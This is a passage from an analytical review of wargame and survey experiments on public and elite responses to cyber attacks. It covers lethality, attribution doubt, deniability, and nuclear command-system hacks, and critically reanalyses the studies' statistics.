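Jensen and Valeriano returned to the question with Sam Whitt in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (2024), which used experimental wargames about militarized disputes between two rival states of equal power. As in 2019, they randomly varied whether the crisis had a cyber trigger and whether participants had cyber response options. Participants with cyber options escalated less because they used them as substitutes for conventional action. Those without them took more conventional, escalatory actions, whatever had triggered the crisis.

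This answers part of the objection. The researchers assigned cyber options at random and looked at what participants did as well as what posture they preferred. The experiment therefore showed directly that cyber options reduced the use of conventional force, at least among people playing this game. This is a stronger result than the one from 2019, when cyber options didn't change people's overall posture.

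Choosing a cyber attack over a show of force may not make the crisis safer. If researchers rank the cyber attack as less escalatory, that choice counts as de-escalation by definition, even if an opponent would rank the two the other way around.

The result about triggers suggests that an opponent might escalate even when a cyber attack is meant as a step back from a crisis. If the United States hacks a rival that has no useful cyber weapons of its own, the rival is in much the same position as the participants who faced a cyber trigger without cyber responses, and those participants turned to conventional escalation. Cyber options may therefore help leaders step back only when both sides have them. This inference may not hold, because a cyber attack that starts a crisis may provoke people more than one that replaces an expected airstrike.

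Tantalus, the game run by Booth and Reddie, provides some evidence that cyber options help leaders step back. Players issued deterrent threats far less often against possible cyber operations than against possible kinetic attacks. Booth and Reddie suggest that players had resigned themselves to being hacked. If governments feel the same way, they may let a cyber attack pass in a crisis, which they must do for the attack to serve as an off-ramp. But Tantalus didn't compare crises with and without cyber options.

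Researchers could make that comparison with a similar format. Two live teams would play several rounds of a crisis, with cyber weapons randomly assigned to neither, one or both of them. The researchers would record how much force the teams had used by the end. They would no longer have to decide in advance which moves were calming, because they could judge that partly from the opposing team's next move.

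## The view that deaths and damage decide, whatever the weapon

If the effects-based view is right, cyber attacks have provoked little escalation so far only because they have done little harm, and a cyber attack that killed people would create the same demand for force as a missile strike that killed the same number.

American officials have often taken this position. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that cyber operations that directly cause death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as a use of force. A year later, a Pentagon task force advised the government to regard a cyber attack as it would any other attack.

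Several experiments show that deaths change opinion a great deal, at least when the dead are fellow citizens. But most of these experiments describe only cyber attacks, so they can't show whether the weapon also matters. The main exception is the multi-country experiment by Shandler and colleagues.

### Seven deaths on a railway

In October 2018 the researchers showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel a realistic television news report about a terrorist attack on their country's railways. In the lethal versions, either a cyber attack or a conventional one derailed a train, killing seven passengers and injuring ten. In the non-lethal versions, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. A control group watched no report. The main experiment had 1,848 respondents, and a pilot brought the total to 2,028.

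Respondents then rated their support for retaliatory strikes from 1 to 6. The score averages four questions, which covered cyber strikes and missile strikes against military and civilian targets. These are the averages for the three countries together:

| Support for strikes (1 to 6) | Conventional attack | Cyber attack | Effect of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, nobody dies | 3.23 | 3.02 | −0.21 |
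| Seven people die | 3.42 | 3.26 | −0.16 |
| Effect of the deaths | +0.19 | +0.24 | |

Shandler and colleagues conclude that people respond to cyber terrorism as they do to conventional terrorism, but only when it kills. They call this a "lethality threshold." This is narrower than the view that only effects matter, because the weapon can still matter when nobody dies.

The averages only weakly support even this narrower claim. Deaths reduced the gap between the weapons from 0.21 to 0.16 points, a change so small that it could easily be chance. After Shandler and colleagues adjusted for respondents' politics, age and other characteristics, the lethal cyber attack still drew 0.15 points less support than the lethal conventional one. The p-value was 0.08, which means that if the weapon made no difference, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 8 percent of the time. That misses the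 usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance, but it doesn't show that the gap is zero. The p-value implies a plausible range from about 0.3 points less support after the cyber attack to almost no difference.

Across lethal and non-lethal attacks combined, cyber attacks drew 0.19 points less support for strikes than conventional ones. Across both weapons combined, non-lethal attacks drew 0.21 points less support than lethal ones. The weapon therefore mattered nearly as much as the deaths. A cyber attack that killed seven people produced about the same support for strikes as a conventional theft that killed nobody. A higher death toll might have produced results that favored the effects-based view, but this experiment didn't include one.

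According to the study's abstract, only lethal cyber terrorism triggers strong support for retaliation, but the control group, who had watched no report, scored 3.33, slightly higher than people who had watched the lethal cyber attack. The researchers suspected that when the control group were asked about striking back at an attack they had not seen, they imagined a very deadly one, and a follow-up with 737 people supported this explanation. The control group's score is therefore a poor measure of public opinion before an attack, so the experiment can rank the four attacks against each other but can't show how much any of them raised support for force.

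### What anger explains

Schneider's explanations for restraint depend on how a cyber attack makes people feel, and Shandler and colleagues measured those feelings. All four reports made people angrier and more anxious than the control group. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether these emotions led to support for strikes.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of watching a cyber attack report on support for strikes worked through anger. Watching the report raised anger by 0.66 points on a six-point scale. Holding constant whether people had watched a report, each extra point of anger went with 0.15 points more support for strikes. Multiplying the two gives an effect through anger of about 0.10 points. For conventional attacks, the same calculation is 0.91 times 0.12, or about 0.11 points. When the researchers tested anxiety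 and perceived threat in place of anger, neither explained support for strikes in this way.

The researchers randomly assigned who watched a report, so the first equation measures a real effect of watching. The second equation is weaker because they did not randomly assign people's level of anger. Hot-tempered people may get angrier at the news and also like military force for unrelated reasons, in which case the 0.15 figure would be too high. The researchers controlled for politics, age, gender and country, and calculated that any trait they had missed would need an implausibly large influence to erase the result. Changing anger directly, for instance by following the same news report with either a soothing or a furious speech, would give stronger evidence.

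Overall, people who watched a report of a cyber attack supported strikes 0.31 points less than the control group did. Support therefore did not increase relative to that group, although Shandler and colleagues write that anger accounts for much of the "increased support" after an attack. Anger raised support by 0.10 points, but everything else lowered it by 0.41, probably because the control group had imagined something worse.

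Lower anger doesn't seem to be the main reason people hold back after a cyber attack, either. The lethal cyber attack left people slightly less angry than the lethal conventional one, at 2.21 points compared with 2.38. If each point of anger adds 0.12 to 0.15 points of support, this difference explains only 0.02 or 0.03 of the 0.16-point gap in support between the two attacks.

Later work by the same team also provides good evidence that cyber attacks upset people about as much as conventional ones do. *Cyberattacks, Psychological Distress, and Military Escalation* (Shandler, Gross and Canetti, 2023) pooled 18 of the team's own experiments, including unpublished ones, with 6,020 respondents. Each experiment compared a cyber attack with a conventional attack that had the same outcome. The cyber attacks caused slightly less anger, anxiety and sense of threat, by 0.07 standard deviations (a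 standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The difference between seeing a cyber attack and seeing no attack was ten times as large.

### Deaths against dollars

Kreps and Das found a much larger effect of deaths in *Warring from the Virtual to the Real* (2017). They told 2,000 Americans, recruited through Mechanical Turk, about a Russian cyber attack on the United States. In some versions the attack drained money from bank accounts. In others it caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants, and people died. Kreps and Das also varied three other features:

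- the scale of the harm, with either hundreds or thousands of victims and a theft of either $3 billion or $30 billion
- how certain intelligence officials were that Russia was responsible
- whether both political parties accepted that finding

The deadly attack raised support for airstrikes by about 32 percentage points, far more than any other feature. Across all the versions, about a third of respondents supported airstrikes, which implies roughly one in six after the theft and one in two after the meltdown. Agreement between the parties raised support for them by about 6 points. The deaths had no effect on support for sanctions or a retaliatory cyber attack.

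Some of the 32 points may be due to the meltdown itself, since radiation frightens people in a way that a bank theft doesn't. Kreps and Das acknowledge that the two scenarios differ in kind, but say this was nearly inevitable if they wanted to test the effect of American deaths.

A roughly tenfold increase in harm raised support for airstrikes by less than 4 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. People apparently cared much more about whether anyone had died than about how many had.

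For *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) ran a conjoint experiment on Americans that varied a cyber attack's economic damage, casualties, type of attacker and other features. Respondents generally preferred to answer with a cyber attack, but they became gradually more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increased. They also wanted harsher retaliation against terrorist groups and state agencies than against individuals or civilian hackers.

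Respondents in Leal and Musgrave's study favored the harshest retaliation for attacks that killed people, especially many people, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). But they thought billions of dollars in damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. The attacker's motive and the kind of target mattered less. Leal and Musgrave conclude that there is "no bright line" between severe and less severe attacks.

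That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a lethality threshold, because it implies that a large enough financial loss can have the same effect as a few deaths. The thieves in the railway experiment took only tens of millions, which may have been too little. Kreps and Das described a theft of billions, but they compared it with hundreds or thousands of deaths, and people could reasonably think that hundreds of deaths are worse than a $30 billion theft and that three deaths are not. The public may differ from the players in the Naval War College's 2017 game, who found no amount of economic damage that counted automatically, as any death did.

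People also don't judge a cyber attack by its physical damage alone. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, asked 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel which attacks they would call cyberterrorism. Respondents were at least as likely to use the term for attacks that stole and released sensitive data as for attacks that caused explosions. Calling an attack terrorism can allow governments to use counterterrorism powers and can add to public fear and anger, though people who use the term don't necessarily want to bomb those responsible.

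### When the dead are allies

Deaths had no clear effect on Americans' support for retaliation when the victims were citizens of an ally. In December 2022, *Public Opinion and Alliance Commitments in Cybersecurity* (2024) gave 1,424 Americans a scenario in which either Russia launched a destructive cyber attack on Britain or China launched one on Japan. Half the respondents read that more than a hundred people in the allied country had died. Half read a reminder that the United States and the ally had promised to defend each other.

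The reminder raised support for a retaliatory cyber attack, and so did using Russia and Britain as the countries, but neither significantly affected support for conventional military retaliation. The hundred deaths had no significant effect on support for either kind of retaliation.

The researchers suggest that Americans react strongly when an attack kills Americans but may not be as concerned about an ally's citizens. This makes sense if deaths lead people to want retaliation by making them angry, since most people are probably angrier about deaths in their own country. But the survey's wording also differed from that of earlier ones. It asked whether the United States should retaliate "despite the possibility of an equivalent retaliatory strike," and this warning may have made people cautious regardless of who had died. Some respondents may also have doubted the scenario. Deaths reduced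 support for a cyber response among those who knew more about cybersecurity, possibly because they knew that such deadly attacks had not happened.

In an earlier experiment, Guenther and Musgrave (2022) asked Americans about Russian cyber attacks on a NATO ally and found that casualties did increase support for helping the ally. It is therefore too early to say that foreign deaths don't matter. But harm alone doesn't easily explain the Russia–Britain result, because that experiment described the same harm whichever ally was attacked.

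### Where the two views disagree

Both views predict a mild response to a cyber attack that kills nobody, so such cases can't show which is right. In 2020 Israel stopped an attack, reportedly linked to Iran, that aimed to add chlorine to its water supply. A few years earlier, American authorities had reported that Russian hackers had got into the control rooms of power plants. Neither government made much of a public military response. Shandler and colleagues offer these cases as anecdotal support for a lethality threshold, but they also make a means-based argument, that the public would surely have demanded more if foreign agents had physically broken into the sites.

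The real disagreement is over a cyber attack that kills as many people as a kinetic one. Kreps and Schneider's firebreak experiment and the railway experiment both made this comparison:

| | Kreps and Schneider | Shandler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths described | Thousands | Seven |
| Respondents | Americans | Americans, Britons and Israelis |
| Response measured | Airstrikes | Cyber and missile strikes, averaged |
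| Support after a conventional attack | 55% | 3.42 out of 6 |
| Support after a cyber attack | 42% | 3.26 out of 6 |

Both experiments found less support for force after the cyber attack, though the difference in the railway experiment could be due to chance. Both results are consistent with the weapon having a modest effect. Deaths appear to have a larger effect, at least among Americans asked about airstrikes. Kreps and Das found a 32-point effect for deaths, while the effect of the weapon was 13 points.

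The railway experiment may understate the effect of the weapon because its score combines cyber strikes with missile strikes. Leal and Musgrave found that people like to answer a cyber attack with a cyber attack. If the railway hack made respondents favor cyber strikes more and missile strikes less, the two changes would partly cancel out in the combined score.

On the other hand, Kreps and Schneider may have found a larger gap because their respondents struggled to picture hackers killing thousands of people. Seven deaths in a derailment are easy to imagine, especially after a convincing news report. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, Allison and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their respondents preferred cyber strikes to every other kind. They say people probably saw cyber operations as less destructive and less likely to escalate.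 If the same is true of Kreps and Schneider's respondents, the gap should shrink as the harm becomes more vivid.

The results by country are inconclusive. Britons and Israelis each supported strikes 0.25 points less after the lethal cyber attack than after the lethal conventional one, while Americans supported them about equally, at 3.24 and 3.21. The American result fits poorly with the firebreak view, since Kreps and Schneider found their gap among Americans. But each version had only about 120 respondents per country, so the margin of error on these gaps is about 0.3 points either way.

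Some of the remaining gap may come from uncertainty about the attacker rather than from the weapon or the harm. In the cyber reports, nobody had yet identified the attacker, and respondents may have expected hackers to be harder to find than bombers.

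## The view that doubt about the attacker decides

It is usually clear where a missile came from, but investigators may need weeks to trace malware and often can't publish their evidence. A respondent who reads about a hacked power station may therefore hold back for fear of bombing the wrong country, rather than because hacking seems less serious than bombing.

Experiments give good evidence that doubt makes people less willing to retaliate, but it is much less clear that doubt explains the gap between responses to cyber and kinetic attacks. The American officials in the Naval War College games knew who had hacked them, and they still didn't respond.

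### How sure people want to be

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin present doubt about the attacker as a rival to both the means-based and the effects-based views. They described an attack to members of the public and varied its means, the harm it did, and the certainty and timing of its attribution (the judgment of who carried it out). Certainty and timing together make an attack more or less covert, and this covertness affected support for retaliation more than anything else in the experiment. Support was high whether the attack was large or small, so they found no evidence for the effects-based view.

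Timing might matter because a hack can go unnoticed for months. The SolarWinds operation had been under way since March 2020, but nobody discovered it until December, whereas a missile strike is noticed at once. By the time a government names the hackers, public anger may have faded, and a military response may look more like a new attack than like self-defense. The pollsters who asked Americans about SolarWinds warned in The National Interest that a delayed response may do more to raise the risk of escalation than to deter the next hack.

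Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, looked for the level of certainty at which Americans start to support a response. They showed 2,025 people pairs of situations. In a typical pair, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources are 70 percent certain that China hacked the United States in one situation and 40 percent certain that Britain did in the other. The situations also differed in the proposed retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate, and participants said which course they preferred.

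Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, and the researchers put the threshold for support at about 60 percent certainty. However, respondents required more certainty to retaliate against allies than against rivals. At 50 percent certainty, for example, they were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

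Doubt therefore restrains people least in the crises where restraint matters most. If the power fails during a confrontation with China, most Americans will suspect China, whatever investigators have found. At 50 percent certainty, there is an even chance that someone else was responsible or that there was no attack. According to Georgia Tech, a supposedly major cyber attack on a Florida water plant turned out to be an employee's mistake.

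Kreps and Das found that stating more certainty about the attacker made no appreciable difference to support for any response, from sanctions to airstrikes. Their experiment described Russian attacks on American banks and nuclear plants, and told some respondents that Russia was "probably" responsible and others that it was "almost certainly" responsible. They suspect that people can't tell the two phrases apart, and cite research in which some people took "almost certainly" to mean the lower probability.

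Another possible explanation is that support may level off once people are about 60 percent sure, and both groups were already past that point. In Good Authority's *Americans are united on retaliating against Russian cyberattacks*, Kreps and Das report that the CIA defines "probably" as a likelihood of 63 to 86 percent and "almost certainly" as 87 to 99 percent. A comparison of 40 percent with 70 percent might have shown a large effect. Russia is also a rival, so respondents were unlikely to give it much benefit of the doubt.

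Agreement between the political parties did raise support for airstrikes. It also raised support for sanctions and for a retaliatory cyber attack by about 6 percentage points. People may judge an attribution more by who vouches for it than by the probability attached to it. If so, a government that is privately certain who attacked could still face a doubtful public.

Deaths strongly affected the views of Kreps and Das's respondents, while the scale of the attack made no difference to Hedgecock and Sukin's. The findings may differ partly because of which responses were measured. In Kreps and Das's survey, deaths raised support only for airstrikes, not for sanctions or a cyber attack. If all kinds of retaliation are counted together, such an effect may not show up, because deaths can change which kind people want without changing the total.

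In tabletop games that The Republic of Agora (2025) describes, players also responded more slowly and tentatively as they grew less certain that a government was behind the attack. One comment was "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." Attribution was most uncertain in the game about Russia, but that game also had its own scenario, so doubt wasn't the only difference between it and the others.

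### Less escalation, weaker deterrence

Doubt about who attacked can restrain the victim while encouraging the attacker. Jardine and Porter (2020), in *Pick Your Poison*, call this the attribution paradox. In their experiment, which also asked people to choose between alternatives, weak attribution reduced support for the more severe forms of retaliation. They conclude that this doubt limits escalation but is a problem for deterrence.

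Doubt about who launched an attack can make each attack less likely to start a war but also lead to more attacks. Suppose that an attack is worth 10 units to the state that launches it, and that retaliation would do that state 30 units of harm. If the chance of retaliation is 50 percent, the expected harm is 15, and the attack isn't worth launching. If the victim's public won't support retaliation without firmer proof, and this cuts the chance to 25 percent, the expected harm drops to 7.5 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

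The overall risk of war depends on both the number of attacks and the chance that each one leads to war. If doubt about who attacked halves that chance but triples the number of attacks, the overall risk rises. Survey experiments can estimate only how people respond to an attack that has already happened.

### Deniability without doubt

Sukin and Hedgecock argue that uncertainty about the facts is only part of the problem. They treat deniability as a separate factor, which they define as the attacker's ability to disown an attack even when hardly anyone doubts who did it. Iran, for example, said it had nothing to do with the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities, although video footage pointed to its involvement. Similarly, few people wondered who had sent the soldiers without insignia, the "little green men," into Ukraine.

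A denial can be useful even if few people believe it. The victim may be unable to prove its case without revealing how it detected the hackers or which flaws in its networks remain open. Without that proof, other countries may see its retaliation as unjustified. Both governments may also prefer silence, because an open accusation would lead hawks at home to demand a response.

States can make an attack deniable by choosing an unusual weapon or by using a proxy, a group that fights on a state's behalf. Even if everyone knows that Iran funds a militia, outsiders can't know whether Iran ordered a particular raid, and Iran can say the militia acted on its own.

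Sukin and Hedgecock expected deniable attacks to make escalation more likely but retaliation less intense. On a ten-rung escalation ladder, a victim who answers a rung-two attack with a rung-four reply has escalated, while one who answers a rung-nine attack with a rung-eight reply has de-escalated, even though the rung-eight reply is far more violent than the rung-four one. They placed deniable attacks on the lower rungs, where a further step up has milder consequences, so they expected states to be more willing to take one.

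In *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, Pischedda and Cheon test the effect of a denial more directly. In May 2022 they gave 854 US residents a fictional report of an explosion at a base in Poland that NATO used to send weapons to Ukraine. In the report, intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but couldn't rule out an accident. The two versions differed only in whether Russia claimed responsibility or denied it.

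The denial had no statistically significant effect on support for an airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for going to war with Russian forces there. The claim of responsibility should also have removed any doubt about whether the explosion was an accident, so this result fits poorly with both the view that uncertainty decides how people respond and the idea that deniability calms them. However, the explosion wasn't a cyber attack, and research on denials is mixed overall.

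### What 735 cadets chose

To test their theory, Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of whom were within two years of becoming army officers. The cadets read a scenario in which American forces were in Somalia to train local units that fought pirates and terrorists. An attacker had just crossed the border and engaged US forces in a coastal city, causing casualties to four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians.

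The researchers randomly varied the type of attack (a "cyberattack" or an "armed attack") and the attacker (the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor). About 120 cadets read each of the six versions. The casualties were the same in every version, although the researchers didn't explain in the vignette how hackers who had crossed a border would cause them.

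Cadets who read about a group with no named sponsor first said which state, if any, they thought was behind it. Each cadet then picked one preferred response. The military options were a kinetic or cyber operation against either the state or the insurgents. Cadets could also choose sanctions, a public denunciation or no response.

By the researchers' measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyber attack and 5.0 percent after a kinetic one. About a third responded to a cyber attack with kinetic force, while 12 percent responded to a kinetic attack with a cyber operation. At first sight, this is strong evidence against the firebreak and seems to reverse the usual finding.

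But the most violent option, a kinetic strike on a state, was about 8 points less popular after a cyber attack than after a kinetic one. The researchers measured escalation relative to the initial attack, so the cadets could escalate more often after a cyber attack and still want milder responses.

### How the coding counts escalation

Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as proportional if it matched the original attack in both weapon and type of target. They counted it as escalation if it moved from cyber to kinetic means, or from a proxy to the state behind it, even if it became milder in the other respect. They counted all other responses as de-escalation.

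For an attack by the Iranian-sponsored group, the rules work out as follows:

| Cadet's choice | After a cyber attack | After a kinetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic strike on Iran | Escalation | Escalation |
| Cyber attack on Iran | Escalation | Escalation |
| Kinetic strike on the group | Escalation | Proportional |
| Cyber attack on the group | Proportional | De-escalation |
| Sanctions, denunciation or nothing | De-escalation | De-escalation |

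If every cadet would bomb the insurgents whatever weapon the insurgents had used, the measure would count all the cadets as escalating after a cyber attack and none after a kinetic attack. It would show a gap of 100 percentage points even though the cadets chose the same response to attacks that caused the same casualties.

After a kinetic attack by the Iranian army, no available response can count as escalation, because the attack already involves the more serious weapon and the more serious attacker. A cadet who wanted to answer a skirmish in Somalia by bombing Tehran would have to choose a kinetic operation against the state, which counts as proportional because the list of responses doesn't distinguish a small raid from a large air campaign.

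The researchers recognize that the menu leaves less room to escalate after a kinetic attack. They consider this a feature of real crises, since no ladder goes up forever. To show that it doesn't explain everything, they calculated what would happen if cadets chose at random, and compared that with what cadets did after attacks by the Iranian-sponsored group:

| Response | Cyber attack: random choice | Cyber attack: cadets | Kinetic attack: random choice | Kinetic attack: cadets |
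|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 43% | 16% | 57% | 43% |
| Proportional | 14% | 30% | 14% | 48% |
| Escalate | 43% | 54% | 29% | 9% |

The random figures correspond to a menu of seven equally likely options. Three of the seven count as escalation after a cyber attack, which gives 43 percent, and two of them do after a kinetic attack, which gives 29 percent. (The published list has eight options. With eight, the figures would be about 38 and 25 percent.)

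Cadets therefore escalated 11 points more often than chance after the cyber attack and 20 points less often than chance after the kinetic one. The raw gap between the two attacks is 45 points, but random choice alone would produce 14 of them. The cadets' choices were clearly not random, but they differed from chance more in restraint after the kinetic attack than in escalation after the cyber attack.

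The headline figures look weaker when they too are compared with random choice. If the three attackers were equally common and every cadet had the full menu of responses, random choice would produce escalation about 38 percent of the time after cyber attacks and 19 percent after kinetic ones. The cadets escalated 40.7 percent of the time after cyber attacks, which is close to the random rate, and 5.0 percent after kinetic ones. Both random rates should be a little lower, because 104 of the 245 cadets who read about the group with no named sponsor thought that no state supported it, and so presumably had no state to strike.

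Random choice is also a poor standard for judging preferences. The hundred imaginary cadets who always bomb the insurgents would easily exceed the 43 percent baseline without caring which weapon the insurgents had used. Exceeding the baseline can therefore show that cadets had preferences, but not that a cyber attack made them more aggressive.

Sukin and Hedgecock checked their result with two other measures of escalation, each counting only one kind of threshold, such as the move from cyber to kinetic means. These measures have the same problem, because a cadet who reads about a kinetic attack can't cross from cyber to kinetic, however angry he or she is.

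### What the weapon changed

A better test of the firebreak is to ignore the starting point and compare how many cadets wanted kinetic force after each attack. In the researchers' regression estimates, a cyber attack raised the share of cadets who preferred a cyber response by 32 points compared with a kinetic attack. The share who preferred a military response of either kind, cyber or kinetic, rose by only about 6 points, which could be chance, so the share who preferred kinetic force must have fallen by about 27 points.

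Since about a third of cadets chose kinetic force after a cyber attack, something like 60 percent must have chosen it after a kinetic attack with the same casualties. The difference is about twice the 13-point gap that Kreps and Schneider found among the American public. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because each cadet could pick only one response. A cadet who would have accepted either a kinetic or a cyber response but slightly preferred the cyber one counts as rejecting kinetic force.

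Still, the experiment that seems to show more escalation after cyber attacks contains some of the strongest evidence that people respond to them with less force. It also counts against the view that only an attack's effects determine the response, since casualties were the same throughout the experiment.

A third of these cadets, who are probably more hawkish than civilians, were willing to answer a cyber attack with physical force. That rules out a stricter version of the firebreak, in which cyber conflict stays in cyberspace. Sukin and Hedgecock describe the cadets' preference for responding in kind as moderate and "stopping short of true firebreaks." Their results do support a firebreak if it only has to make physical force less likely.

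The results also cast doubt on Jensen and Valeriano's idea that leaders will use cyber operations to step back from a crisis. Every cadet who read about a kinetic attack could have chosen a cyber operation as a milder reply, but only 12 percent did. Many more de-escalated in other ways, since 43 percent of responses to kinetic attacks counted as de-escalation.

The experiment doesn't show whether deniability contributed to the cadets' restraint. The vignette stated who had attacked, and the attacker didn't deny it. The researchers assumed that a cyber attack is more deniable than a kinetic one, so their comparison can't separate deniability from everything else people associate with hacking.

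The share of cadets who wanted military action against a state, cyber or kinetic, was about 6 percentage points higher after a cyber attack than after a kinetic one, a difference that could be due to chance. If the cyber attack had made cadets doubt Iran's responsibility, they should have been less willing to strike Iran. The cyber attack changed the weapon cadets wanted to use but had little effect on their choice of target. A preference for responding in kind explains this better than doubt does.

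The identity of the attacker had a much larger effect on the choice of target. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent of cadets preferred a kinetic strike on Iran. When the Iranian-sponsored group attacked, only 7 percent preferred a kinetic strike on Iran, even though 71 percent of the cadets who read that version thought the group had strong ties to Iran. When no sponsor was named, 72 percent wanted to retaliate against the insurgents and 8 percent against the state they suspected.

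Using a proxy therefore seems to protect a state quite well, even when most people recognize the state's role. But deniability may not be the reason. The insurgents carried out the attack, and a cadet who thinks that people who attack Americans should be punished will target them first, however sure the cadet is that Iran supported them. A version of the scenario in which Iran openly admitted ordering the raid would show how much of the protection depends on deniability.

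The cadets' explanations suggest that doubt about the attacker was a minor concern. Far more often, cadets wanted a response that matched the attack and wouldn't start a larger war. In their written answers, words beginning with "proport-," such as "proportional," appeared 89 times, and words beginning with "escal-" appeared 49 times. One cadet did worry that the United States couldn't prove Iran's role and would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran directly, but Sukin and Hedgecock report that such answers were relatively rare.

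## The view that restraint depends on the crisis and on what is attacked

The West Point cadets responded to a skirmish in Somalia that posed no threat to the United States itself. Their wish for a proportional response is a poor guide to what a government would do if a nuclear-armed neighbor had invaded and found a way to hack the government's nuclear launch system. Even if such a hack killed no one, it could be more dangerous than one that killed hundreds, because a country that can't launch its nuclear weapons can't use them to deter an attack.

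Several scholars expect states to respond to cyber attacks with restraint in calm times, and with much less of it when war seems close or the target is something the state can't do without. The wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer described in 2023 is the best experimental evidence for this view, but supports it only in part. Players hacked much more as the crisis worsened, but the fear of being hacked made them more careful with nuclear weapons.

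### A way into the enemy's nuclear command system

Schneider and colleagues ran their game between May 2018 and May 2020 in the United States, Thailand, Norway and Argentina, and finally online. Of the 580 players, 71 percent were American and 73 percent were men. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 27 percent had worked in government. About one in six was an expert on nuclear weapons, and a similar share were experts on cyber operations. Indian and Pakistani specialists took part in one session, and a former head of state played online.

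Each team governed "Our State," whose neighbor, "Other State," was equally strong. In the first scenario, Other State took over the disputed region after stirring up an uprising there, and threatened to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces, and considered using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a way to hack into Other State's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. Teams with the vulnerability learned from their intelligence service that Other State had the same kind of access to their own system. The researchers described both hacks in almost the same words, as likely to work but for an unknown length of time.

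This design tested three predictions. If fear of being hacked leads to war, vulnerable teams should use their nuclear weapons while they still can. If uncertainty makes people cautious, vulnerable teams should hold back. If confidence leads to war, the teams with an exploit should be the most aggressive.

In the first scenario, teams relied mostly on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, although 40 percent hacked military targets and 30 percent hacked civilian ones. After the invasion, 85 percent launched air attacks and 37 percent planned an invasion of their own. Nobody used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. The results differed by condition:

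| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Teams playing the second scenario | 24 | 26 | 23 | 24 |

The team counts in Schneider and colleagues' paper imply that about eight of the 97 teams used nuclear weapons. If those eight had been drawn at random, the chance that all of them had the exploit would be only about 0.4 percent, so the link between having the exploit and using nuclear weapons is probably real. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is a difference of only about two teams, so it means little.

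Most players who used the exploit said they wanted to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In their written plans for the second scenario, 43 teams described an attack on Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on hacking, nineteen combined hacking with physical attacks such as air strikes, and four planned physical attacks alone. One team intended to hack the command system, bomb the nuclear weapons and then retake the lost territory.

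The researchers think the exploit encourages such strikes because it briefly makes bombing a nuclear power look safe. The nineteen combined plans are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Nearly every team with the exploit used it in the second scenario, so almost any bombing those teams planned would have accompanied a hack. The comparison between conditions is more convincing, because teams with only the exploit were more likely to choose air or naval strikes on nuclear forces.

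### Why fear and confidence had different effects

Of the players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. No team's plan gave fear of being hacked as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Many theorists had expected vulnerable states to follow a "use them or lose them" logic, but a first strike is attractive only if the weapons are likely to work. A team that doubted its own launch system risked starting a nuclear war that only the enemy could fight. One player had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real."

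The vulnerability created a different danger, because some teams let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or handed the decision to an automatic system so that a hack couldn't prevent retaliation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system.

Most teams with an exploit launched that kind of attack in the second scenario. Many players called it a "less escalatory option," partly because they expected it to stay covert. If one of these teams had faced the team with the standing order, its cautious choice could have started a nuclear war. The team with the order planned to tell Other State about it, which might have deterred the attack, but the game had no live opponents to test whether such a warning would work.

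Schneider and colleagues attribute the heavy use of the exploit to overconfidence. Players trusted their own hack more than they feared the enemy's, although the two were described the same way. Some vulnerable teams planned to patch their systems even though the organizers had told them there was no known fix. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit planned to hack Other State's nuclear command despite having read that they had no access to it.

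That last result is the clearest sign of overconfidence, though players may have gotten the idea of such an attack from the response form, which listed it among its sixteen actions. Teams that did have the exploit weren't obviously wrong to rely on it, since the organizers had said it would probably succeed.

Being vulnerable discouraged hacking in the first, milder scenario. There, 45 percent of the teams with only the exploit used it, about twice the share among teams that were also vulnerable. After the invasion, 82 percent of the exploit-only teams and 92 percent of the teams that were also vulnerable used it. Fear of being hacked in return had apparently stopped deterring them. One vulnerable team reasoned that its own system was probably compromised already, so it should hack first to buy time.

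Some of this increase may have come from the order of play. Every team played the milder scenario first, and many players said they were saving the exploit for later. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need some teams to start with the invasion.

### Calm times and acute crises

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis set out four mechanisms to explain when cyber operations calm a crisis and when they inflame it:

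| Mechanism | Conditions | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure Release | Relative peace, or both sides badly want to limit the conflict | States hack each other instead of using force |
| Spark | Tension between states in cyberspace | Hacking causes a crisis, which may lead to armed conflict |
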